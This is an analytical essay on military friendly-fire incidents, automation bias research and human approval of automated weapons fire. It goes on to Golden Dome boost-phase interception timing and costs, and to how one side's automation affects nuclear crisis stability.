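On 8 January 2020 Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. About three minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran, an Iranian mobile air-defence unit fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people aboard died.

According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved that night and its crew had not realigned the radar with north. Its direction readings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the city's airport seemed to be flying towards Tehran. The operator took it for a hostile target and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message never went through. The rules forbade him to fire in that situation, but he launched a missile, then a second about half a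 minute later.

A Canadian forensic team concluded in 2021 that the shootdown was not premeditated, but complained that Iran had left much unexplained. If the Iranian account is right, the radar gave a false reading because people had misaligned it. A person, not an automatic system, decided to fire, working alone and with only that radar.

### Two jets nobody expected

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. An investigation found that the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

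The Gettysburg carries Aegis, as the Vincennes did, but this time the data were poor. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The identification equipment had been faulty for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it. Watchstanders believed both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their displays showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and they mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

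Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the officer in charge of the group's battle watch gave no order to hold fire. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a decision is wrong. The two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart.

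### Friendly fire over the Gulf in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait late on 1 March 2026, US Eastern time. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members were safe (JNS, *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

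Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot, flying an F/A-18, fired three missiles at the three jets. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and had declared the aircraft hostile when they appeared on radar. Central Command declined to comment on that account. If it is correct, the "air defences" were a pilot rather than a missile battery, and the pilot fired after other people had misidentified the jets.

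More recently, an American F-16 crashed off Oman on 4 December 2026, and the cause remains unexplained. A drone boat rescued the pilot. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reported that Central Command was still investigating. According to the New York Times, as cited in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026), the leading theory is that a second F-16 shot the jet down. Its pilot may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile without realising that he had locked on to the other jet. The rival theory is that an Iranian missile hit it. Neither these reports nor those on Kuwait mention a weapon firing in automatic mode.

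### The same questions put to each case

| Case | What the equipment reported | What the people believed | Who or what released the shot | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter was descending to attack | The captain | Stress; data distorted by expectation |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The crew | Broad criteria; failed identification; no outside link |
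| US F-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The same; the officer meant only to get ready | The computer, once launchers were ready | The officer should have aborted (Hawley disagrees) |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft approaching Tehran | A hostile target | The operator, without permission | Misaligned radar; failed communications |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | Two unknown aircraft | Cruise missiles; all friendly jets had landed | The ship's crew | Poor training, cohesion and backup |
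| US F-15Es, 2026 | Aircraft on radar | Hostile aircraft | Reportedly a pilot | Investigation not published |

Only the F-18 in 2003 was shot down by a weapon that fired without somebody deciding to shoot at that target. Militaries have mostly kept automatic firing away from aircraft, so this doesn't show that people are more dangerous than computers. The list also leaves out times when an operator held fire and nobody wrote a report. Marine Corps Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, which gives a rough idea of how rare the Navy's error was. One friendly-fire incident in more than 200 attacks looks much better than Patriot's two in 11 engagements, although the Navy's figure is per attack and Patriot's is per shot.

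CSET describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards its people, and each service made the kind of mistake its bias encouraged. Patriot crews accepted labels they should have questioned. The Vincennes's crew disregarded accurate data, and the Gettysburg's crew filled a gap in the data with what they expected to see.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

CSET divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Shooting down the Tornado was a clear error of commission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to accept it.

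Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), using a task close to the one air-defence crews face. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

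People changed their answers about 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often. After AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

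The curve is real but shallow, and background in AI predicted individual behaviour poorly. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The study therefore measured reliance on advice, and a high rate shows bias only if people relied on the advice more than its accuracy justified.

In a 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes directly. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Because the AI was right in about half the rounds, the chance of following it when it was wrong was about twice as high. Using a statistical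 model, they estimated that chance at 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total for the public, 1,592, is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560).

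The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better evidence, though its cause is uncertain. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were still more resistant after the researchers controlled for practice scores and AI background. Military training may explain the difference, or it may come from whatever leads people to apply to West Point. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

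Other recent experiments suggest that people often give machines too little weight. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. They were strongly averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Showing them the reasons behind a recommendation reduced the aversion and led to more careful judgements. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people underused AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But the participants put in less effort when the AI was confident.

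These results seem to conflict with the Patriot cases, but the conditions were very different. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser was wrong half the time and respondents had a picture to examine. A Patriot operator had no picture and little experience of the system being wrong. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments therefore probably understate how readily a crew would accept a reliable system's rare mistake. They also provide little evidence about errors of omission, which the aircraft test could not measure.

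### Operators who only watch

Hawley worries more about how months of watching a machine affect a person than about automation bias, which concerns how the person treats the machine's answer. He argues that people are very bad at monitoring a system and intervening only when something goes wrong, for several reasons that reinforce each other.

Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is tiring, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what is happening before acting, and an engagement may not allow time for that. Over longer periods, operators also lose the skill needed to take over, as do airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations that call for a skilled person are also the hardest to simulate.

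Automation therefore tends to increase the training a crew needs. Operators have to understand how the computer reaches its conclusions as well as how to do the job themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shoot-downs, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

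The Army then added oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews testing new software were still making errors like those of 2003, particularly when an exercise departed from its script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

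Hawley's evidence comes from one weapon and one army, and he had long argued for the conclusions he reached. But he wrote down his prediction about ten years before the events, whereas most explanations of accidents are written afterwards.

### When approval is a real check

An operator improves on the computer only by refusing a larger share of the shots at friendly aircraft than of the shots at real threats. In an invented example, a computer labels 1,000 tracks as hostile, but 50 of them are friendly. An operator with other sources of information refuses 80 per cent of the shots at friendly aircraft and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the shots at real threats. An operator who sees only the computer's label cannot tell the two groups apart, so if he refuses 4 per cent of shots, he refuses 4 per cent of each group.

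| Tracks labelled hostile | Operator | Friendly aircraft saved | Real threats not fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and drones, 50 of 1,000 friendly | Has other information | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 |
| Aircraft and drones, 50 of 1,000 friendly | Sees only the label | 2 of 50 | 38 of 950 |
| Ballistic missiles, 1 of 1,000 friendly | Has other information | 0.8 of 1 | 20 of 999 |

If the second operator never refuses, he only adds a delay to automatic mode, and if he sometimes refuses, he does more harm than good. Even the first operator does more harm than good against ballistic missiles, because the computer is so seldom wrong about them that he would let through about 20 missiles for each aircraft he saved. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for fact-checking, where the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people.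 The computer's confidence is a less reliable guide in air defence, since Patriot gave definite classifications to both of the tracks it misidentified.

Operators therefore most need information that does not come through the computer making the recommendation. With a link to other radars, the crew that shot down the Tornado might have seen that it was an aircraft flying home. The operator who shot down flight 752 could not reach the people who knew that an airliner had just taken off. Explanations can also help by showing the evidence behind a label, but they can't reveal an error in that evidence.

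More time helps only if the crew uses it to seek information that could identify the aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes had almost four minutes and the Patriot crew about one, yet both fired. Much of the useful human work happens before an engagement begins. The errors behind the Gettysburg shootdown accumulated over hours and weeks, as crews tolerated faulty identification equipment and not every unit received the air-defence plan. An accurate list of the friendly aircraft still in the air would have helped the Gettysburg's crew more than another ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

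Training determines whether anyone notices a conflict between sources. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases, instead of rehearsing procedures, until they learn when to trust the system. He also warns that during a saturation attack, operators who supervise too closely can hold back a system that is right, and may be overwhelmed themselves.

An operator also needs the authority to refuse and the expectation that a reasonable refusal will not be punished. The Army trained its crews to trust Patriot without question, and its board then recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not overruled the system. Sailors on the Gettysburg could in principle have objected, but the Navy found that they did not object forcefully enough. Stanislav Petrov, who reported the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 as false, had doubts about the system and a way to report them.

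A rule against firing without permission does not give commanders the power to stop a launch. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 needed permission and launched without it, because nothing physically prevented him. A lock that opened only with a code from the command centre would have saved 176 people. It would also have left the unit unable to shoot at a real cruise missile whenever its communications failed, much as, after the shoot-downs of 2003, the Air Force's permission rule left Patriot unable to defend itself in time.

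## Golden Dome and interception in the first minutes of flight

Requiring permission to fire an interceptor works only if the target is still within reach when permission arrives. An interceptor designed to hit a long-range missile while its engines are burning has about three minutes at most, including the time taken to decide to fire. The United States plans to put such interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025.

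### Aims, layers and cost

The current American homeland defence is a single layer of interceptors in Alaska and California, which try to hit warheads in space. The Pentagon designed it for a small North Korean attack. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, Trump's order calls for a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China, and for protecting the country's second-strike forces. The new system's layers would include ways to stop missiles before launch (by cyber attack, for example), interceptors in orbit, on land and at sea, and satellites to track missiles and relay data.

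Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's space policy chief, told senators in April 2026 that Golden Dome would defend against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks" (the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026)). A defence that reliably stopped decapitation strikes would remove much of the case for automating American retaliation, because the president would survive to make the decision. Senator Angus King asked why deterrence, which had worked against the Soviet Union, was no longer enough. Berkowitz replied that the United States now faced several nuclear-armed rivals, and that stability could not depend on leaving American society vulnerable to retaliation.

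Officials estimate that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the cost of a defence like the one in the order at $1.191 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the CBO's version has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten missiles at once. Thin air at the interceptors' altitude slows them, and they could fall and burn up within about five years, so the Pentagon would have to keep replacing them. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the system's purchase cost of roughly $1 trillion.

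The CBO called its $1.2 trillion estimate "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), because the Pentagon has published few details. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at the think tank CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and type of space interceptors the programme would need. The official budget could not pay for anything like the CBO's orbital layer, which alone would cost about $700 billion, so the Pentagon must expect either much cheaper interceptors or far fewer of them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress in April that the space-based interceptors might be left out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

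The Space Force has signed 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, with 12 companies to develop the interceptors, and plans to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028 (La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*). A separate contract with a ceiling of $151 billion allows more than 2,400 companies to compete for other work. General Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first operational site was ready and that the whole system would have an operational capability by the summer of 2028 (MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*).

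The programme's early tests have concentrated on the command software. Guetlein said his office had tested it successfully in December 2025 and the summer of 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), one test took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests checked the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest distances the military had used so far. Neither man said whether people or computers made the firing decisions. The results therefore show that officials are satisfied with the connections, but they don't show how the system would choose its targets.

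### How much automation officials want

At the Air and Space Forces Association's conference on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, compare this to a slider. Guetlein did not say how far the automation would go.

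Other current and former officials differ on how much to automate. In February 2026 a Pentagon official said that AI would sort large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which would leave the decision with a person (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, goes further and argues that the command system must make its decisions without human input, because attacks by many missiles at once leave too little time (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025).

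The Army plans to automate operators' work by listing everything they do at their terminals, identifying the data they rely on, writing down the rules by which they decide, and programming algorithms to apply those rules (Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025)). This could work well for routine steps, but it is less likely to capture what operators do when the data are wrong, which is when the crews in the friendly-fire cases most needed to use their own judgment.

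Some of the pressure for automation comes from the number of missiles that might have to be intercepted. Slides from an industry meeting in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Defense One (2025) quoted the explanation that planners are no longer preparing only for the dozen or so missiles that North Korea or Iran might fire. A person could approve one plan for a whole salvo, as with Patriot and Iron Dome. In the boost phase, however, even a single missile leaves almost no time for approval.

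### What a 30-second wait costs

A missile's bright exhaust makes it easy to see during its boost phase, and one hit then can stop all its warheads and decoys before it releases them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the boost phase of current ICBMs at three to five minutes, slightly less than the range Blair used. Satellites need the first 30 to 45 seconds to detect the launch, and the system needs another 15 to 20 seconds to estimate the missile's course well enough to aim.

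Waiting for human approval reduces the area an interceptor can cover. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second and has 120 seconds to reach the missile. It can reach targets up to 480 kilometres away. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor has only 90 seconds and its reach falls to 360 kilometres. The area it covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so that area falls to 56 per cent of the original. Covering the original area would take about 1.8 times as many interceptors.

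The American Physical Society modelled the problem in more detail for two North Korean ICBMs. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for about 289 seconds, while the newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for only about 170 seconds.

| American Physical Society's estimates | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest time to fire, after launch | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest interception that protects the whole continental United States | 260 seconds | 145 seconds |
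| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 195 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Reach lost by a 30-second wait (5 km/s interceptor) | about 120 km | about 135 km |
| Space-based interceptors needed against one missile | at least 400 | at least 1,600 |
| Space-based interceptors needed against ten | about 4,000 | about 16,000 |

The simplified method gives a loss of 150 kilometres for an interceptor of that speed. This overstates the loss a little, partly because a real interceptor spends some of its flight climbing.

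For interceptors on ships or drones, the reach lost by waiting to fire can decide whether a defence is possible. The ships and drones have to stay far enough from the North Korean coast to be safe from its air defences, while the missile flies away from them over China. Against a Hwasong-18 aimed at Los Angeles, the American Physical Society found only a very small patch of sea from which an interceptor could succeed if it fired immediately, and none if it waited 30 seconds. For a missile aimed at Boston, there was no such place even without a wait.

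Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of geography, but each one passes over North Korea only briefly, so hundreds or thousands must be in orbit for one to be in the right place. The figures in the table assume that the system fires "almost automatically". The American Physical Society did not publish figures for a slower system, but the square rule gives a rough idea. The interceptor's flight time is 1.95 times as long against the Hwasong-15 as against the Hwasong-18, and 1.95 squared is 3.8, close to the fourfold difference in the number of interceptors needed. Applying the same rule to a delay gives the following estimates.

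| Time to approve the shot | Interceptors per Hwasong-15 | Interceptors per Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 10 seconds | 440 | 2,000 |
| 30 seconds | 560 | 3,300 |
| 60 seconds | 830 | 10,000 |

These estimates are probably too low for long delays, because they ignore the time an interceptor needs to pick up speed. Still, they suggest that physics does not rule out a short human approval, though the delay would make the system more expensive. The CBO's constellation works out at 780 interceptors per missile, between the American Physical Society's two figures. At the same average price, enlarging it to allow for a 10-second approval would cost roughly $80 billion to $160 billion, a large sum compared with an official budget of $185 billion for the whole programme.

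The benefit of spending money to give an officer ten seconds to decide is doubtful. In that time the officer could confirm that the country was in a crisis or that nobody had announced a space launch, but could hardly examine the object's track. The American Physical Society's definition of "decision time" covers human approval and any extra time for checking whether the object is an ICBM, another missile or a deliberate fake, and whether the defence is working properly. Firing "almost automatically" therefore leaves out further computer checks as well. Better sensors and machine learning might recover some of that time, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

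An opponent can further shorten the time available for interception by building missiles that burn out faster. Defense One (2026) notes that both superpowers showed during the Cold War that they could build solid-fuel missiles with shorter burn times, and expects Russia, China and North Korea to do the same. Cutting 30 seconds from a missile's burn reduces the time for interception by about as much as a 30-second wait. A defender that had already given up human approval to save time could not make up the loss that way.

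Some advocates would instead use the orbiting interceptors in the midcourse phase, after the engines have burned out, when there might be 15 minutes to reach the target. By the same square rule, taking 30 seconds to approve a shot would then raise the number of interceptors needed by only about 7 per cent. But by that point the missile may have released decoys that are very hard to tell from the warhead, so the person approving the shot might not know which object to target.

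### Launches that are not attacks

The system would have to recognise an attack within about a minute of launch, and many launches carry satellites or astronauts, or are missile tests. The American Physical Society points out that a defence against North Korea would have to fire several interceptors, perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory, and that any that missed would come down in China or Russia. It concludes that the system would need to identify a threatening launch with very high confidence, although there would be almost no time to gain that confidence.

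The threshold from the first section, M / (M + F), also applies to interception. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead on a major city could kill a million people. If an interceptor had an even chance of preventing that, holding fire against a real attack would mean 500,000 more deaths on average (F). Suppose a mistaken shot had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, which makes M one million. The system should then fire only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that the launch is an attack. If a mistaken shot endangered only three astronauts on a rocket, the threshold would be close to zero. A mistaken interception over a nuclear-armed country could therefore do much more harm than one by Patriot, though still far less on average than a mistaken retaliation.

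The longer the system stays in automatic mode, the more likely it is to make such a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the countries it watches make a total of 70 space launches a year and that it mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. The chance of at least one mistaken shot would be about 50 per cent over ten years in automatic mode, but about 0.3 per cent if commanders used that mode only for a two-week crisis. This is the best argument for Guetlein's approach of keeping people in control in peacetime. The error rate might well rise in a war, though, because a country that had lost satellites would launch replacements at short notice and without announcing them.

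Some of the difficult cases are policy questions that sensor data cannot settle. A country may launch an ICBM as a test, and somebody has to decide in advance whether the system may shoot it down. The defence also generally cannot know a missile's target early in its flight, because the missile can turn after launch. In the first minute, the defence therefore could not apply a rule that allowed shots only at missiles bound for the United States.

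Even a correct shot may do harm. An interceptor can destroy the rocket without destroying the warhead, which would then fall short of its target and might explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The American Physical Society calls this the shortfall problem and doubts that the defence could time its shots to avoid it. The risk may be worth taking to save a city, but whoever writes the firing rules also decides which other places may be endangered.

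Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what happens when an object looks like a launch but could also be debris. In 1979, officers needed a conference call to assess a falling rocket body, and a boost-phase system would have no time for one. A cautious rule would prevent the system from firing at doubtful objects, but holding fire can also be deadly. They give the example of Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, where a hostile drone arrived in January 2024 at the same time as a returning friendly one. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the hostile drone killed three soldiers.

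The system will also have to hold fire on some real missiles. Each orbiting interceptor can be used only once, and the CBO's constellation could engage only ten targets at a time. The American Physical Society lists decoy rockets launched alongside ICBMs among the countermeasures North Korea could probably manage. If the system fired at every launch, an attacker could use cheap rockets to exhaust the interceptors within reach. If it saved interceptors for likelier threats, software would decide in seconds which missiles to leave to the ground-based layers, and possibly which cities to put at greater risk.

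### Who turns up the automation

Guetlein said that automation could increase as the threat accelerates, but he didn't say who would decide that the threat had accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant list this first among the open questions. No official has publicly said who has this authority, but the rules may exist in secret, since Guetlein says his office shares the architecture with people who need to know it and deliberately withholds it from the public.

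The president could hold the authority over the interceptors or pass it to the commander responsible for defending North America, much like predelegation. Either way, somebody would have to switch the system to automatic mode before the missile took off, because the best moment to fire comes 45 to 65 seconds after launch. Nobody could brief a president in that time, since the warning teams alone take about four minutes to report on Blair's timeline.

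Requiring human approval in peacetime would therefore make interception less likely. Suppose the constellation is just large enough to keep one interceptor within reach of any North Korean launch site if it fires immediately. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve a shot, an interceptor would be within reach of a Hwasong-15 only about 72 per cent of the time, and of a Hwasong-18 about 49 per cent. Human control might still be worth that loss, and other layers of the defence could still intercept the missile. But Berkowitz's list of threats includes accidental and unauthorised launches, which, like a surprise attack, could come in peacetime, when the system would be slowest to respond.

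Software could solve the timing problem by switching the system to automatic mode itself, for example when it detected several launches at once. But people would then control neither the shot nor the switch to automatic mode. An enemy who learned what triggered the switch could also set it off with decoy rockets, or attack without triggering it. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise this danger too, and it gives the Pentagon a good reason to keep the trigger secret. But secrecy would make it harder for anyone outside the military to judge whether the trigger was sensible.

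Someone must also be able to reduce the automation again. Orbiting interceptors would need a lock that nobody could release by accident, as an officer released Patriot's in 2003, and a communications link that could restore the lock even during an attack on satellites and ground stations. Guetlein told the Senate that some parts of Golden Dome could operate while disconnected from the wider network. This makes the system harder to disable, but a disconnected part might keep firing after an order to stop unless its designers make it hold fire when it loses contact.

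### Writing and rehearsing the rules in advance

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that nobody can approve each shot in a large attack, but they think people can still keep control by writing the rules beforehand and practising with them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of incoming rockets. A radar detection can set off its sirens within seconds, with no person involved, because officials settled the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for Golden Dome's interceptors to be settled and rehearsed in the same way, long before the interceptors are needed.

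People writing a rule in peacetime can consider legal advice, allies' objections and the history of false alarms, which an officer with ten seconds to decide cannot do. But a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a mistaken interception might hit another country's rocket. The Israeli rules also improved through constant use against real attacks, whereas no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States.

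Engineers could still rehearse by connecting the command software to live satellite data, leaving the weapons disconnected, and recording what it would have done at every foreign space launch and missile test. With 70 launches a year, they could soon discover if it mistook one in ten for an attack. Showing that it mistook fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 launches without an error, or more than 40 years of data. Simulated launches could fill part of the gap, but they would cover only situations that somebody had thought of. The trial would also show how quickly the software recognised real ICBMs in tests, but not how it would cope with decoys, jamming and hundreds of missiles at once.

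The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* raises the related problem of responsibility. Software in space systems already acts in milliseconds, under rules that people wrote months earlier, before any accountable person can reconstruct what happened. Complete records would let investigators trace a mistaken shot to a bad rule, sensor or decision to switch on automatic mode, but would not help the commander stop it.

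Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rules that connect sensors to weapons, a model to rehearse them or a test to prove them. They conclude that the government "has not yet bought the decision". This may be a little harsh, since a group of companies is building the command network and the programme has tested it twice. But neither Guetlein nor Gibson has described a test in which commanders had to decide when to hand over control or the software had to refuse a shot. Gibson's office plans larger and more complex tests over the next year, if Congress provides the money. Most of the 2027 funding depends on a special budget bill, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome*.

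## How one side's automation changes the other side's choices in a crisis

The United States wants Golden Dome to protect it, but Russian and Chinese planners must work out how many of their missiles would get past it and whether they would need to launch sooner for enough to get through. Faster automation on one side can shorten the time the other side has to decide, even if neither government wants a war.

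### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he suspects that the householder thinks so. Schelling asked whether the same thing could happen between two rational governments, with a small initial chance of attack growing as each side responded to the other's fear.

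In a simplified version of this multiplier, each side in a crisis has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and every percentage point of danger it sees in the other side adds k points to its own chance of attacking. If both sides judge each other correctly, each side's total chance of attacking, p, satisfies p = 1% + k × p, so p = 1% / (1 − k). With k at 0.5 the chance doubles to 2 per cent, and with k at 0.9 it reaches 10 per cent. If k is 1 or more, each side's fear keeps increasing the other's until one of them attacks.

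The value of k depends mostly on how much a government would gain by attacking first. If its weapons would survive an attack, it can wait, and k is close to zero. A system that guarantees retaliation should therefore lower k, which was the Soviet designers' argument for Perimeter. A system that launches on warning may fire by mistake, so it raises the initial 1 per cent, and the other side has to allow for that.

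One side's automation can change how likely the other side should think its own alarms are to be real. In the earlier example of two independent sensors on a quiet day, an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real, because the daily chance of an attack was only 1 in 100,000. Suppose the opponent then installs a machine that launches by mistake once every 27 years, the rate for two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms. The daily chance of an attack rises to about 11 in 100,000, and the same alarm is now 99 per cent likely to be real. A president who thought that holding fire during a real attack would do a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken launch should have waited before but should now fire, even though the opponent is no more hostile.

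Schelling also pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For the same money, guarding more strictly against one error usually makes the other more likely. A government that feared its opponent's automatic launcher would probably guard more strictly against missing an attack. It would then be more likely to fire on a false alarm, and the opponent would have to allow for that too.

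### Measuring the advantage of striking first

In the late 1980s, analysts at the RAND Corporation tried to measure the incentive to attack that two opposing nuclear forces create. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, defines the term as the condition in which neither superpower thinks the two sides' forces give the other a motive to strike first in a crisis. This is narrower than crisis stability because it leaves out panic, anger and misjudgement.

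For each superpower, Kent and Thaler estimated how bad the outcome would be if it struck first and if its enemy did. Each estimate combined the damage the side would suffer with the damage its enemy would escape, which counted for less. They divided the first estimate by the second, then multiplied the two superpowers' ratios. A result close to 1 means neither side gains much by going first, and a result close to 0 means at least one side gains a great deal.

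Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals, and that cuts alone might reduce stability. Schelling gives the example of a country that needs 100 missiles left after an attack, when each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs 200 to bring it down to 100 on average. If it has 400, the enemy needs 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs 2,400. An agreement to cut from 800 missiles to 200 would therefore reduce the number the enemy needs to a twelfth.

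A ratio of costs cannot predict when a frightened leader would strike first. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, therefore treated stability as the likelihood that nobody strikes first over a given period, and tried to model how leaders would decide. This approach is more relevant, but its assumptions about people are much harder to check than a missile's accuracy.

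### What 90 interceptions do to 400 warheads

Suppose a state has 400 warheads and would lose 75 per cent of them in a first strike, as in the middle case of Schelling's example. Its opponent has a missile defence that can intercept 90 warheads. If the state rides out the attack, 100 warheads survive and 10 get through the defence. If it launches on warning, it fires all 400 and 310 get through.

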